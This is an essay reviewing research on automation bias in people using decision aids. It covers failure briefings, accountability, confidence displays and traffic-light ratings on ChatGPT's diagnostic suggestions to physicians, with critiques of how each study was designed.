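A course can teach people that AI makes mistakes without telling them much about the particular model they are using. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about a model helped 418 lay people in Britain judge its predictions. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with the model's melanoma score, a score for the reliability of the prediction and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy.

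Before starting, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident ones, a third saw unconfident ones and a fourth saw both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

Learning about the limitation changed how well people's ratings of individual predictions matched the model's performance, but only on some measures and only in comparison with the group that saw no examples. It did not reliably change scores on a general trust questionnaire. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Ventura and colleagues also found no sign that the match improved over the 15 cases, during which participants never learned which predictions were right.

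They conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Participants received one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust in individual predictions and the model's performance. The introductions explained about another 3%. But part of this difference comes from how the gap is calculated. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70 out of 100 whatever they see. If the model is right in 70% of one set of cases and 50% of another, the gap is 0 for the first set and 20 for the second, even though nobody noticed that the second was worse. In the trust ratings themselves, the sets explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions 5.4%.

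The experiment measured ratings, so it can't show whether anyone would have acted on a wrong prediction. General warnings about chatbots raise a similar problem. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, found that explaining the risks changed how much they trusted language models, but only those who already had accurate knowledge became more confident about deciding when to rely on them. Someone can trust chatbots less in general and still not know whether to double-check an answer about a medication.

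### Making people answer for their decisions

Users who know that an aid makes errors may still not bother to look for them. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

Feeling accountable and being held accountable can each occur without the other. In the 1998 study with the false engine-fire message, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots might well feel accountable, check more and make fewer errors whatever an experimenter says, so the link does not show that accountability caused the checking.

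In a later experiment with 181 participants, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced omission and commission errors. Accountability for other aspects of the work did not have the same benefit.

The benefit may have come from goal-setting rather than accountability. Telling people that they will have to justify their accuracy also tells them that accuracy is the goal. They might have done just as well with an accuracy target they didn't have to justify meeting. The benefit depended on what people had to justify, which fits this explanation, but it would also fit if people put their effort into whatever they expected to be questioned about. A group with the same goal but no accountability would help to separate the two explanations.

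The distinction may matter less to an employer than the choice of what to hold employees accountable for. A hospital that holds its doctors accountable mainly for how many patients they see should not expect them to spend more time checking an aid's advice, and they may check it less.

A smaller experiment suggests that accountability might help most with a poor aid. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. Accountability may have led students to catch more of the poorer aid's errors. It could also have made students with the better aid do worse, for example by rejecting more of its correct advice.

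### Showing how far to trust each output

Being more motivated to check does not help people know where to look. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a display that might help them know, using an aid for detecting and handling icing in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

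Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The display may therefore have helped some pilots recover after following wrong advice, not only reject it, so the number of stalls doesn't measure how many commission errors the display prevented.

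Separate confidence values can be more useful than an overall figure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time, so about six of every 20 outputs are wrong. A user who checks ten at random will on average check three of the wrong ones. Now suppose the aid marks ten outputs as safe, of which 95% are right, and ten as doubtful, of which 45% are right. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, but a user who checks only the doubtful outputs will on average check 5.5 of the six errors. However, that user will accept any error among the outputs marked as safe.

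*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI system's performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but information about how it had done on similar past cases did, especially when the system was wrong but confident. In those cases the system's confidence would have misled users, so they needed other information about its reliability. Participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better.

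### Traffic lights on ChatGPT's suggestions

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups and asked them to diagnose six cases. Both groups could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on medical benchmarks, followed by a rating and a coloured light for each suggestion.

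According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three AI models, including GPT-5.1 itself, rated their confidence in each suggestion. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it reached 100%.

Qazi and colleagues found that physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence of some benefit, but its size is uncertain. Because the two additions always appeared together, the trial can't show which of them helped, though Wang's results suggest it was probably the lights.

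The 7.6-point gain is an average over flawed and correct suggestions, so it could hide a loss on the correct ones. A gain of 15 points on the flawed suggestions and no change on the correct ones would average about the same as a gain of 20 and a loss of 5. The rule for the lights makes such a loss plausible. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, a correct suggestion with an average rating of 88% would get a red light, and a physician might reject it.

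Even a small loss on correct suggestions would matter in practice, because far fewer than half of the suggestions should be wrong. In a hypothetical case where one suggestion in 20 is flawed, lights that raised scores by 20 points on flawed suggestions and lowered them by 5 on correct ones would lower the average score by almost 4 points. Anyone considering such a display therefore needs separate results for correct and incorrect advice.

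The planted errors may also have made the lights look more useful than they would be in a clinic. An AI model can probably spot an error that a researcher inserted into a good answer more easily than one it would make itself. If all three models shared the same misconception, they might give a wrong diagnosis a green light. A fairer trial would use mistakes that ChatGPT made itself.

### How these measures compare with failure training

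Only some of the research on these measures tested whether people followed wrong outputs less often.

| Measure | What it is meant to change | Evidence on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or order to verify | Attention to checking | No detectable reduction in commission errors |
| Briefing about the errors | Knowledge that errors occur | Fewer commission errors among students, no detectable effect among aircrews |
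| Showing a model's limitations | Knowledge of when errors occur | Trust ratings only |
| Accountability | Motivation to check | Fewer errors when people answered for accuracy or overall performance, but no effect in the 1998 pilot study |
| Confidence signals | Information about which output to doubt | Fewer stalls among pilots and higher diagnostic scores among physicians |

The AutoCAMS training experiments compared only two of these measures, a warning alone and practice with failures. People who practiced with failures checked more than those who were only warned, but neither experiment established that the practice reduced commission errors.

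These comparisons don't show how failure training would fare against a detailed explanation of the errors, accountability or a confidence display. Results from the separate experiments can't be compared directly, because wrong directives followed, stalls and diagnostic scores aren't measured on the same scale. The experiments also differed in their aids, their users and the effort needed to check.

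The choice of countermeasure may depend on which failure is most likely. A confidence display can mark a doubtful diagnosis, but there is nothing to mark when the aid gives no alarm. Practice with missed alarms made people less likely to overlook the first one in the AutoCAMS test, whereas Skitka's briefing had no effect on omission errors. When the aid gives false diagnoses, a display could help even people who have had failure training, because they know the aid is sometimes wrong but not which diagnosis to doubt.

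Some people also open the contradictory readings without taking them in. A red light or expecting to have to justify a decision might make them read the values properly, or just open more fields.
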